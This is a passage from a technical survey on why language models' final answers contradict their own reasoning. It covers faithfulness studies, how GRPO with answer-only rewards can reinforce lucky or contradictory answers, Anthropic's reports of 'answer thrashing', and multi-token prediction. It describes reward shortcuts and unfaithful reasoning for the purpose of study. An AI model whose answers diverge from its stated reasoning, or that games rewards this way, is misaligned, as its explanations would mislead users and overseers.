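Addition was the clearest case of answers that did not depend on the reasoning. The model got 78 percent of the sums right with its own steps, 77 percent with correct steps and 76 percent with random digits in the steps. A hint at a wrong answer cut its accuracy to 23 percent. On GSM8K word problems, correct steps raised accuracy from 74 to 100 percent and random numbers lowered it to 2 percent. The hint had almost no effect there.

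Bao and colleagues take this to mean that mismatches are rarest when the answer depends only on the reasoning. The extremes in the table fit this pattern, but GPT-4 doesn't follow it well. GPT-4 made consistency errors in 17.8 percent of multiplications, which they classed as a causal chain, and in 6 percent of ProofWriter problems, classed as a full connection. The classes also depend on significance tests, which detect smaller effects in larger samples. With GPT-3.5-Turbo's own reasoning, the hint lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on 600 ProofWriter problems, which counted as an effect, and by 2.5 points on 204 FOLIO problems, which did not.

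They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. Changing the reasoning altered accuracy by an average of 20.4 points in the base model, 17.9 after supervised fine-tuning, and 13.8 after further training on people's preferences between replies. For changes to the instructions, the effects were 11.1, 15.6 and 6.6 points. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the same loss, so the differences between the first two versions probably reflect the training examples, though these differences are small and come from one model. Adding two worked examples to GPT-3.5-Turbo's prompt worked better, raising the influence of the reasoning from 20.8 to 25.1 points and halving that of the instructions.

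Larger models didn't reliably come closer to a causal chain. GPT-4 was much more accurate than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but each matched the chain on only two of six tasks. Bao and colleagues concluded that size alone might not fix the problem. The models they tested are now too old to show whether greater size has since fixed it.

### How short-sighted the training is

People often call next-token prediction short-sighted because each term of the loss scores a single token. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes several meanings of this claim. Training discourages a model from ignoring what comes later in the text, since predicting the next move in a chess game may require considering the replies to it. Training also doesn't favor using all the computation at each position for the very next token, because a transformer's later positions draw on the activations at earlier ones.

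To see why, let *θ*ᵢ stand for the model's parameters as used at position *i*, and let *ℓ*ⱼ be the loss at position *j*. The loss changes with *θ*ᵢ at the rate

∂*L*/∂*θ*ᵢ = Σ ∂*ℓ*ⱼ/∂*θ*ᵢ, summed over all *j* ≥ *i*.

The terms with *j* greater than *i* adjust the computation at position *i* so that it helps predict later tokens. A wrong answer at the end of an example can therefore change how the model processes the question at the beginning.

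Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much these terms matter by training models without them. On an artificial task that required the model to prepare intermediate results in advance, normal training worked, but training without the terms hardly beat always guessing zero. On ordinary text, the difference was slight. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 nats per token with normal training and 3.40 without the terms, while a model that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. This suggests that most of what helped with later tokens was also useful for the next token.

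A difference of 0.12 nats is small compared with 5.33, but it is nearly 50 times the 0.0025 nats at stake in the answer-token example. The difference also grew with model size in a second experiment, which used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Both experiments used passages of only 64 tokens, so they provide little evidence about whether a model prepares an answer hundreds of tokens ahead.

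A model can prepare useful information without planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it internally represents a later word and that representation causes it to produce both the word and suitable text before it. They gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and amplifying them helped models that had got it wrong.

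This is planning one word ahead. When completing rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen3 models found a rhyme more than half the time and often identified it early, but they seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports something similar for Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion. Researchers could detect information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, but the models relied on the line's last word instead. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier research in which Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme and built a line towards it, so some models initially trained to predict the next token can do this.

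The essay argues that next-token training is also short-sighted because it ignores the consequences of what the model writes. The training text is fixed, so the model's prediction for one token has no effect on which tokens come next. A reader's comment on the essay illustrates this with pairs of numbers. If the first number is 0, the second is always 0 too; otherwise, the second is hard to predict. A model could make its task easier by writing 0 more often, but training doesn't reward this, because it would only make the model less accurate on the first number.

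*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) seems to disagree, since it describes the loss as encouraging a model to make each future token as predictable as possible. The loss does encourage a model to predict the tokens of a given text as well as possible, but it doesn't follow that training favors writing text that is easier to continue.

Consequence-blindness matters for answer-first replies. The loss scores the opening answer only as a prediction of what the author wrote, so a model has no reason to avoid an answer that its explanation will contradict. Likewise, the loss never scores reasoning by whether the model's own answer follows from it. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, scores a model on text it wrote itself, so its earlier tokens can affect the reward for the whole response.

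## How rewarding only correct answers affects agreement

Developers could use reinforcement learning to penalize a model for contradicting its own reasoning, but they often use an answer-only reward instead. To compute this reward, a program compares the final answer with an answer key and usually checks that the response has the required format.

### How GRPO assigns credit

Many developers train reasoning models with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each question, the algorithm

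1. samples a group of responses from the current model
2. gives each response *i* a reward *R*ᵢ, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one
3. compares each reward with the group's average to get an advantage *A*ᵢ
4. adjusts the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

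with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

Cao and colleagues give an example of what this reward can miss. They showed a model a photo and asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. The model reasoned that the cone looked smaller and so must be farther away, and concluded that the trailer was closer. It then answered "traffic cone", which was correct. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to this question:

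| Reasoning favors | Answer | Number of responses | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | Cone | 4 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Trailer | Cone | 1 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Cone | Trailer | 1 | 0 | −1.29 |
| Trailer | Trailer | 2 | 0 | −1.29 |

The response that reasoned incorrectly but happened to give the right answer gets the same advantage as the four sound ones, and the response that reasoned correctly but gave the wrong answer gets the same penalty as the two that were wrong throughout.

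The last step applies the advantage to the whole response. Let *ρ*ᵢ be the response's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when GRPO sampled it. Training maximizes the group average of

min(*ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*ᵢ),

minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The clip function keeps *ρ*ᵢ between the two limits. With *ε* = 0.2, for instance, training gains nothing by making a good response more than 20 percent likelier in one round. Nothing in this formula separates the reasoning from the answer, so the faulty inference about the cone's size becomes more likely along with the correct answer.

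Huang and colleagues argue that both kinds of misplaced credit weaken the link between reasoning and answer. Penalizing sound reasoning, they say, pushes the model towards shorter, more hedged reasoning, while rewarding lucky answers teaches it shortcuts, such as preferring certain option letters.

### What the reward favors on average

A single lucky answer matters less than the table suggests, because training averages over many responses. Suppose that on two-option questions a model reasons its way to the right option 60 percent of the time. It then answers correctly in 90 percent of cases after right reasoning and 20 percent after wrong reasoning. Its overall accuracy is

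0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Before division by the standard deviation, right reasoning has an average advantage of 0.90 − 0.62 = +0.28, and wrong reasoning has 0.20 − 0.62 = −0.42. Training therefore favors right reasoning overall, even though it sometimes reinforces wrong reasoning that reaches a correct answer and penalizes right reasoning that reaches a wrong one.

Rewarding only correct answers encourages a model to follow its reasoning when the reasoning is right and to contradict it when the reasoning is wrong, because the answer that wrong reasoning implies earns no reward. The model can learn to contradict wrong reasoning only if it has some other way to find the correct answer, such as reading it directly from an image.

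In this example, 63 percent of the responses that agree with their reasoning are correct, compared with 57 percent of the mismatches, so the reward barely distinguishes between them. The gap can be even smaller in real models. Cao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after GRPO imply that 75 percent of its consistent responses to visual puzzles were correct, compared with 78 percent of its inconsistent ones, so rewarding only correct answers would not penalize inconsistency there. On CVBench, a test of visual perception, 80 percent of its consistent responses were correct but only about 47 percent of its inconsistent ones, assuming that nearly all its responses were valid. The model contradicted its reasoning more often on the puzzles, where inconsistent responses were no less accurate, than on CVBench (16.3 percent compared with 8.1 percent), but two tasks can't establish a pattern.

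GRPO also stops correcting mismatches once the model reliably answers a question correctly. If all eight responses in a group are correct, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. A response that reached the right answer by contradicting its own reasoning then stays as likely as before.

### Agreement before and after GRPO

Huang and colleagues measured agreement in the same model before and after this kind of training. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on about 165,000 examples with written reasoning. They then trained it with GRPO on 9,200 questions, half about videos and half about images. They rewarded correct answers and the right format, and gave a small bonus to correct responses between 320 and 512 tokens long.

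GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was consistent with the reasoning before it. The test questions came from MathVista, which covers mathematics in images, and MMVU, which asks about videos and requires expert knowledge. Human experts also checked 50 responses from each set. The table shows the percentage of consistent responses.

| Test | Judge | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | GPT-4o-mini | 85.2 | 81.3 |
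| MathVista, 50 responses | Human experts | 88.0 | 82.0 |
| MMVU | GPT-4o-mini | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| MMVU, 50 responses | Human experts | 86.0 | 82.0 |

All four comparisons go in the same direction, but the human check adds little evidence because the drops in agreement it found amount to only three responses on MathVista and two on MMVU. The temperature was 0.01, so randomness in sampling can't explain many of the mismatches.

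Most of the mismatches were there before GRPO. The fine-tuned model was inconsistent in 14.8 percent of MathVista responses and 17.7 percent of MMVU responses, and GRPO added 3.9 and 2.6 points. By that measure, the answer-only reward accounts for about a fifth of the final inconsistency rate on MathVista and an eighth on MMVU. GRPO raised accuracy from 68.0 to 70.4 percent on MathVista but lowered it from 61.3 to 60.8 percent on MMVU.

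Agreement seemed to improve in a second test, in which Huang and colleagues kept the model's reasoning, shuffled the answer options, and had the model answer again. If the answer follows from the content of the reasoning, the model should choose the same option under its new letter.

| Test | Same option after shuffling, before GRPO (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 5.9 | 10.4 |
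| VideoMME | 12.5 | 25.6 |
| MMVU | 31.4 | 49.8 |

The lowest scores are below the 25 percent that guessing among four options would give, so something was steering the model away from its earlier choice. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning examples, whose reasoning often ended with words like "thus the answer is (C)". The model apparently learned to copy the letter, even when the options had been shuffled and the letter marked a different one.

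Less copying could explain both results. A model that always repeats the letter at the end of its reasoning looks consistent to a judge but fails the shuffling test. If GRPO made the model reconsider the options more often instead of copying the letter, it would do better after shuffling but could also contradict its reasoning more often. But the higher scores don't prove that the answers depend more on the reasoning than before, because a model that ignored its reasoning and answered from the video would also pick the same option however the options were ordered.

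Huang and colleagues also looked at which parts of the text the trained model attended to as it answered one video question. Among the options, it attended most to A, the correct one, but it answered C. It attended most of all to the general instructions at the start, which Huang and colleagues see as a sign that it was relying on a shortcut. That is weak evidence, because transformers commonly attend heavily to the opening tokens of a text, regardless of their content.

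### Mismatches as training proceeds

Cao and colleagues tracked mismatches between reasoning and answers during GRPO training. They trained four Qwen models that take images and text, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on visual perception, mathematics with images, and visual puzzles. The reward depended only on the answer's correctness and the format. They saved each model early, midway and late in training and had these versions answer the training questions, which produced about 719,000 valid responses. They used GPT-5 to judge what the reasoning concluded and whether that matched the answer.

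Mismatches were common throughout training and often became more frequent. The judge found fewer on perception tasks, where a model can often read the answer from the image, than on mathematics and puzzles. The table shows the percentage of inconsistent responses after training, measured on separate test questions.

| Model | CVBench (perception) | MathVision | MathVista | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA |
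|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 17.8 | 47.0 | 74.9 | 100 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.6 | 10.8 | 16.1 | 30.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.4 | 25.5 | 10.1 | 32.7 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1 | 15.8 | 9.9 | 16.3 | 12.5 |

All four models were less consistent on puzzles than on perception. The difference between mathematics and perception is less clear, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B was about as consistent on MathVista as on CVBench.

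Cao and colleagues attribute the mismatches to rewarding only the answer. Their results fit that explanation but don't isolate it as the cause, because the earliest versions they compared had already had some GRPO training. Part of the rise in mismatches during training could also come from reasoning that stops without a conclusion, which they count as inconsistent. They tell the judge that the reasoning on puzzles "is often short" and may not name any option. In mathematics, a limit of 512 tokens per response probably cut some reasoning off. Rewarding only the answer doesn't encourage a model to finish its reasoning if it can answer correctly without doing so, but unfinished reasoning is a different failure from reasoning that leads to another answer.

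### Why the two studies find opposite mismatches

When the reasoning and the answer conflicted, the reasoning was usually right in the study of Video-R1-7B, another model trained with GRPO, but the answer was usually right in the models that Cao and colleagues trained.

| | Huang and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Video-R1-7B | Four Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters |
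| Preparation for GRPO | Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | None beyond ordinary instruction tuning |
| Questions | Expert-level questions about videos | Perception, mathematics and puzzles with images |
| Kinds of mismatch reported | Right reasoning with a wrong answer, and the reverse | Contradictions and reasoning without a conclusion |
| More often right | Reasoning (18.4 percent of responses, against 2.5 percent for the reverse) | Answer |

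The underlying model is unlikely to be the cause, because Video-R1-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the four models that Cao and colleagues trained. Video-R1-7B's fine-tuning on written reasoning may matter, but there is no obvious reason why that would make the model give wrong answers after correct reasoning.

The tasks explain part of the difference. Cao and colleagues trained models on 6,500 generated puzzles and tested them on puzzles of the same kind, so a model could learn to recognize the answer without working it out. Its answer would then often be right even when it contradicted its reasoning. A model is less likely to find such a shortcut for an expert-level question about an unfamiliar video, so an answer that contradicts its reasoning is more likely to be wrong.

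But the figure of 18.4 percent is suspiciously high. Video-R1-7B answered 62.9 percent of the MMVU questions correctly, so the figure would mean that about half of its wrong answers followed correct reasoning. If it had given the answers its reasoning implied, it would have scored about 79 percent. None of the models Huang and colleagues tested scored above 66 percent, including the one they trained to be more consistent.

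One possible reason is that their two categories leave out mismatches in which the reasoning and the answer are both wrong, which should be fairly common on hard questions with several options. Yet the two categories add up to 20.9 percent of responses, close to the 20.3 percent that the judge found inconsistent in their own GRPO model on the same test. If they sorted mismatches only by whether the answer was correct, many responses with both wrong would have been counted under "right reasoning".

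The judging in Cao and colleagues' study may have the opposite bias, favoring the answer over the reasoning. Reasoning that reaches no conclusion can't imply the correct answer, but the answer after it can still be correct. If the comparison included these responses, they could count only in favor of the answer. The answer's advantage might be smaller if only contradictions were counted. Different judging could therefore explain much of the disagreement between the studies. A fair comparison would have one judge sort both sets of responses into all the possible combinations of reasoning and answer.

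### Text models and answer thrashing

Both studies used models with at most 7 billion parameters that answer questions about images or videos. The rates they found may not apply to larger models or to text-only questions, where a model can't answer directly from an image or video instead of from its reasoning.

Some of the earlier text results suggest that reinforcement learning can strengthen the role of reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues found fewer unfaithful pairs in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 than in DeepSeek V3, and Cox and colleagues had little success in steering the answers of GPT-OSS-20B, another reasoning model. But the models compared differ in more than the reward, and neither study measured whether an answer agrees with the reasoning before it.

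A more direct example comes from a much larger model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model works out one answer during training but keeps writing another. In one geometry problem, the area *S* of a triangle had to satisfy

−½*S* = −12,

which gives *S* = 24. Claude reached 24 several times but repeatedly wrote 48, at one point adding "I keep writing 48 by accident." Its final reply multiplied both sides by −2, stated that *S* = 24, and then gave the area as 48 cm².

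The correct answer to the triangle problem was 24, but the answer key used for the reward had 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with a wrong answer in the key, and concludes that the reward had trained the model to give an answer that its reasoning then contradicted. Evidence from inside the model supports this for the triangle problem. When Anthropic traced what led to the "48", it found an internal feature that promotes writing that number and was already active while the model was reading the problem. An activation oracle given a token from the problem also described 48 as the standard answer.

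The arithmetic of GRPO shows how a wrong answer key can have this effect, though Anthropic may use a different algorithm. Suppose all eight responses in a group correctly derive 24, but one gives 48 as its final answer, and the key wrongly lists 48. That response gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven get about −0.38 each, so GRPO reinforces only the response that contradicts its own reasoning. Reasoning that leads to 48 would also earn the reward, but if the model is too good at the problem to make that mistake, contradicting its reasoning is the easier way to earn it.

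Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, reports that thrashing also happens without a wrong answer key, such as when the model tries to write one variable name in code and produces another. Anthropic now attributes the behavior more broadly to memorized sequences, of which a memorized answer is one kind. This makes it harder to say how much of the thrashing comes from rewards, since a model can also memorize sequences through next-token training.

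Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01 percent of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70 percent less often than in Opus 4.6, which would put the Opus 4.6 rate at around 3 in 10,000. These figures count only cases where the model visibly struggles with the wrong output, so they don't measure how often answers contradict reasoning. A model that wrote 48 after deriving 24, without visibly struggling, would contradict its own reasoning but might not count as thrashing. In most of the counted cases, the model recovers and gives the right answer in its visible reply, though occasionally it gives up and returns something empty, such as a blank list. Anthropic did not see such distressed episodes in ordinary trial use of Opus 4.6, and expected them to be very rare outside training in both models.

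Anthropic discusses thrashing as a question of model welfare because the text often expresses anger or distress. Its summaries for later models describe such expressions only in general terms. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes the emotional tone of the model's text during training as neutral to mildly positive. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports slightly less frequent distress in the later stages of training than in other recent models. The lower frequency is compatible with less thrashing, but most expressions of distress may have other causes, such as repeated failure at a task.

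## Training models to predict further ahead

Besides changing the reward, developers can change the earlier stage of training, in which the model learns from existing text. They can add a lookahead objective, which trains the model to predict text beyond the next token. One hypothesis is that a model trained to anticipate its explanation would have to work out where the explanation leads before writing "Yes" or "No", so its opening answer would fit the explanation.

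Blondel and colleagues proved that a perfect next-token predictor already takes every possible continuation into account, so in principle models don't need a training objective for looking ahead. The case for such objectives depends on how close real models come to that ideal. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle on which real models fall far short of it.

### The star graph

A star graph has several paths leading out from one start node. The model receives the links in random order, followed by the start and a goal, and has to write the path between them. Here is a small example:

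- 4 → 7 → 2 → 9
- 4 → 1 → 6 → 3

The prompt lists the links as 2→9, 4→1, 6→3, 7→2, 1→6, 4→7, and gives 4 as the start and 9 as the goal. The correct response is 4, 7, 2, 9. Working back from the goal is easy because only 2 leads to 9, only 7 leads to 2, and only 4 leads to 7.

With teacher forcing, the model sees the true earlier nodes whenever it predicts the next one, which makes most of the path trivial.

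| Node to predict | Nodes already shown | Simple rule that works |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | None, because links lead from 4 to both 7 and 1 |
| 2 | 4, 7 | Find the link that leaves 7 |
| 9 | 4, 7, 2 | Find the link that leaves 2 |

Only the choice of 7 requires looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the rule for the other nodes the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. Once a model has learned this rule, the later nodes add almost nothing to the loss, so training on them no longer moves the model towards the backward method, which would also have given it the first step.

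The first step is hard to learn on its own because partial progress doesn't improve the model's answer. A model that correctly goes back from 9 to 2 and then makes a mistake is still guessing between 7 and 1. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training must then search through combinations of operations with nothing to guide it. With 10 possible operations at each of four steps, there would be 10,000 combinations. They acknowledge that the search is much shorter if a model tends to repeat one operation, which is all it needs to do in this puzzle. But when they trained GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, to predict only the hard node, its accuracy on two-path graphs stayed at 50 percent.

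They compared ordinary training with two alternatives. In teacherless training, identical placeholders replaced the true earlier nodes, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. In reversed training, training kept the ordinary next-token loss, but the model learned to write the path from the goal to the start. The table shows GPT-2 Large's accuracy on new graphs, in percent.

| Graph | Ordinary | Teacherless | Reversed |
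|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Ordinary training did about as well as picking a path at random. Teacherless training either solved the puzzle or failed completely. When it failed, it was usually because the model couldn't fit even the training examples. Two smaller models trained from scratch solved at most the easiest graph with teacherless training. Where it worked, the model became accurate on the last nodes first, which suggests it was learning to work backwards.

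Reversed training solved every graph in the table without a new training objective. It is similar to writing the reasoning before the answer, since each node follows from what the model has just written. Teacherless training is more relevant to the hypothesis, because the model still has to write the hard choice first.

### A different failure from accumulating errors

The star-graph model goes wrong at its first choice, however short the path. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first step, a small transformer completed nearly every path, even with 40 nodes. This failure is easily confused with the way small errors accumulate as a model writes, which can happen even to a model that has learned the task well.

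They also supplied a random first step, which was often wrong. On all but the largest graphs, the models then followed the path from that step to its end in 96 to 100 percent of cases. The equivalent in an answer-first reply would be a guessed answer followed by an explanation that fits it. The star graph therefore shows how a wrong opening answer can arise, but not why an explanation would contradict it. Lookahead training could still reduce mismatches indirectly, because if the model's opening answer is correct more often, sound reasoning will contradict it less often.

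It is uncertain how far the failure extends beyond such puzzles. Teacherless training also helped a small transformer learn three-digit addition from fewer examples, though reversing the digits of the sum helped more. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested no model larger than GPT-2 Large and say it is unclear whether ordinary text generation has the same problem.

### Multi-token prediction

Teacherless training removes all the true earlier tokens from the response, which makes it impractical for most text. Multi-token prediction keeps them but makes the model predict several coming tokens at each position. With *k* tokens, the loss is

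*L*ₖ = −(1/*k*) Σ log *p*ₘ(*x*ₜ₊ₘ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ),

where the sum runs over every position *t* and every distance *m* from 1 to *k*. Setting *k* = 1 gives the ordinary next-token loss. With *k* = 3 in the example above, the model has to predict 7, 2 and 9 as soon as it has read the start. It hasn't yet seen the 7, so it can't find the 2 by following the link from 7.

In 2024, researchers at Meta introduced a version of multi-token prediction that uses parallel heads, which are small networks on top of a shared model. Each head predicts the token a different number of positions ahead. After training, developers can keep only the next-token head, or keep all the heads to generate text faster.

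DeepSeek used a sequential version to train its model DeepSeek-V3. Each module passes its result to the next, along with the true token in between, so the prediction for distance *m* is

*p*(*x*ₜ₊ₘ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₊ₘ₋₁).

This makes the prediction easier, but it also gives the module the node it needs for the star-graph shortcut.

Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025), in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, insert extra tokens called registers instead of adding heads. They put a register after each ordinary token in the training text and train it to predict the token *d* places ahead, choosing *d* at random for each training sequence, up to a limit. Ordinary tokens can't draw on the registers, so developers can remove the registers after training without changing how the model works. For Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, registers add about 2,000 parameters, compared with 110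 million for each parallel head.

Predicting later tokens exactly may also be unnecessarily hard. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, train a model to rank tokens by how soon they will appear. Within a window of *W* places, a token that next appears *d* places ahead gets the score *W* − *d*. After the start node in the example, with *W* = 4, the scores are 3 for node 7, 2 for node 2 and 1 for node 9. The softmax function turns these scores into target weights that add up to 1, here about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The training loss adds the loss on this ranking to the next-token loss.

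### Gains and null results

Zuhri and colleagues compared these methods on star graphs, using small transformers and 300,000 training examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | 3 paths, length 3 | 3 paths, length 5 | 5 paths, length 3 | 5 paths, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Parallel heads, 2 tokens | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Parallel heads, 4 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
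| Sequential modules, 2 tokens | 100 | 32.5 | 100 | 19.2 |
| Sequential modules, 4 tokens | 100 | 33.6 | 100 | 19.3 |
| Token order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Parallel heads did better when they predicted more tokens ahead. Predicting more tokens with sequential modules made almost no difference, perhaps because each module still receives the node just before the one it predicts. GPT-2 Large also solved a range of star graphs when Gerontopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned it with registers.

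The results on ordinary language tasks are much weaker. Zuhri and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and tested them on nine standard benchmarks. At the largest size, parallel heads scored lower than next-token training on most of them. On MMLU, parallel heads scored 38.1 percent, next-token training 39.5 percent and token order 39.7 percent. After further training on mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter models solved 53.5 percent of the GSM8K word problems with next-token training, 50.8 percent with parallel heads and 55.6 percent with token order. On MATH, a harder set, next-token training scored highest.

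This comparison puts parallel heads at a disadvantage. Zuhri and colleagues removed three layers from the shared model to offset the parameters added by the heads, so that the models being compared were the same size during training. They discarded the extra heads after training, so the model that answers the questions has fewer layers than the models it is compared with. That could explain some of the deficit.

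Gerontopoulos and colleagues left the shared model intact when they fine-tuned existing models on worked solutions to math problems. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent after fine-tuning on the original training set and on the largest set they used.

| Model and training set | Next token | Parallel heads | Registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, original | 38.9 | 40.7 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 2B, largest | 69.0 | 69.0 | 70.6 |
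| Llama 3 8B, original | 66.4 | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, largest | 87.3 | 86.4 | 87.6 |

The benefit of registers shrank to 0.3 points for the larger model with the most data. Training with registers takes more computation, but it still did better than next-token training given about the same amount. Predicting further ahead didn't always help. On the original training set, registers worked best when predicting at most four tokens ahead, and with a limit of six they beat next-token training by only 1 point.

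In these solutions the reasoning comes before the answer, so higher accuracy could come from better reasoning, from answers that match the reasoning more reliably, or from both. Neither study separated these two effects.

Planning tasks also give mixed results. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on paths through random networks of 100 nodes, then tested them on new routes, some of which required combining several pieces of known paths. On the hardest routes, predicting two tokens with parallel heads raised accuracy from 30.8 to 36.1 percent. On the easiest, it lowered accuracy from 92.6 to 92.0 percent, and predicting three tokens lowered it to 90.8 percent. Parallel heads also did worse than next-token training on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, at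 every training set size.

Their analysis identifies a possible side effect. If the training text contains a path from A through B to C, and the model has learned that D also leads to C, then training it to predict C two steps after A can strengthen a false link from A to D. In a simplified model, such false links had an average weight of 0.16, compared with 1.90 for true links. Although small, a false link is much like an unjustified step in an argument, because it helps the model reach the required end by an invalid route.

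### How a model learns to work backwards

Multi-token prediction must help with planning in some way besides removing the shortcut. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) tested it on binary trees, where every node on the way to the goal has two onward links. The previous node never determines the next one, so the shortcut doesn't work. Here, next-token training did improve with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings.

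To explain this, they analyzed a tiny star graph with the paths 3 → 7 → 2 and 3 → 6 → 0. The prompt is the sequence

3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3,

which consists of four links (3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6), then the goal, 0, and the start, 3. The model must next write the middle node, 6. A transformer with two layers can find it as follows:

1. In the first layer, each position reads the token just before it. The final position, which holds the start, picks up the goal, 0. The 0 in the link 6→0 picks up 6.
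2. In the second layer, the final position searches the links for the 0 it has picked up, and copies what that position picked up, which is 6.

The model has now traced the path backwards from its end. Both training methods could in principle produce this solution, but Huang, Zhou and colleagues prove that they push the first layer in opposite directions. With two-token prediction, the model must also predict the goal, which is always just before the final position. This teaches the first layer to look one position back, and the second layer then only has to learn the matching.

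With next-token training, the only target is the middle node, which appears among the links but never just before the final position. The untrained second layer gives every position equal weight, so it passes back a blurred signal. Training therefore steers the first layer away from the position it needs to read.

The proof depends on strong simplifications. Huang, Zhou and colleagues fix much of the model's structure in advance, including a direct connection from the first layer to the prediction two tokens ahead. They train the layers one after the other, and they assume that attention in the first layer depends only on the distance between positions. They based the fixed parts on what they saw in trained models, and an ordinary eight-layer transformer developed similar attention patterns on larger star graphs. But the proof covers only paths of three nodes and a lookahead of two.

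They also tested small models on two harder kinds of problem. In Countdown, the model has to reach a target by combining given numbers. For example, it can make 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 as (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). In 3-SAT, it has to choose true or false for each variable so that a set of logical conditions all hold. The table shows accuracy in percent by the number of tokens predicted during training.

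| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 3-SAT | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

The improvement on 3-SAT is very large. Like answer-first replies, these problems require the model to work out most of the solution before it can safely write the first token, but their prompts also state what the solution must achieve. The star-graph model can work backwards from the goal in its prompt, whereas a user who asks whether 9677 is prime doesn't tell the model which conclusion the explanation should reach.

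### Objectives without a fixed order

Another approach is to stop training the model in one direction. By the chain rule, the probability of a two-part text can be written in two ways:

*p*(*x*₁) *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) = *p*(*x*₂) *p*(*x*₁ | *x*₂).

Left-to-right training only teaches a model to predict later words from earlier ones. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) argue that this is why models that have learned a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other. A model trained on "Paris is the capital of France" may learn to complete "Paris is the capital of" but not "The capital of France is".

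Their alternative hides a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and trains the model to predict them from the visible ones. On star graphs with two paths, this raised accuracy from 50 to 100 percent. Next-token training on both the original texts and reversed copies reached only 49 percent. The method also let models name a fictional person from a birth date 68 percent of the time, compared with zero for next-token training.

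On facts from Wikipedia, accuracy in the reverse direction rose only from 4.3 to 7.9 percent, and accuracy in the original direction fell from 14 to 11 percent. Kitouni and colleagues explain that the objective is hard to optimize because distant text is uncertain. Predicting the next word is far easier than predicting the last word of a novel from a small part of it.

This training is attractive for text that gives the answer first because it sometimes hides the opening "No" and shows the explanation. The model then has to learn which answer the explanation supports. It gets no practice at this from left-to-right training on the same text. It can use what it learned directly only if it writes the explanation before settling on an answer, as a diffusion model can.

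### Diffusion models that fix the answer early

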